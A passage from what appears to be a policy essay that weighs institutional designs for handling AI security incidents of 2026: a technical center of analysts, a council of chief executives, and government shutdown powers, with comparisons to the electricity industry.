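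The technical center would have been the most useful design for the incidents of 2026. Most of them needed somebody to search records, recognize a pattern and notify the right person, which doesn't require a chief executive. Analysts who could compare test records from several developers might have spotted the open connection months earlier, as CRISP's analysts spotted Volt Typhoon. This is far from certain, because Anthropic's first search missed one of its own incidents and the developers might refuse to share the records.

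The center's weakness is that its analysts cannot make a company accept a large loss. In the spring of 2026, before any of the disclosures, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from its products to security and related work and paused most new features. Only senior management can order a change that large. Analysts who found a dangerous flaw in a best-selling model would need a way to reach those managers quickly, and the managers would need to have thought about the decision in advance.

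These designs are compatible, and the electricity industry has versions of all three. AI developers should probably start with the technical center and a reporting duty, which address problems they have already had. A small council of chief executives would be easy to add if it handled only emergencies. Shutdown powers would take longer because Congress would have to decide when officials could use them. Until then, the government is likely to fall back on tools such as export controls.
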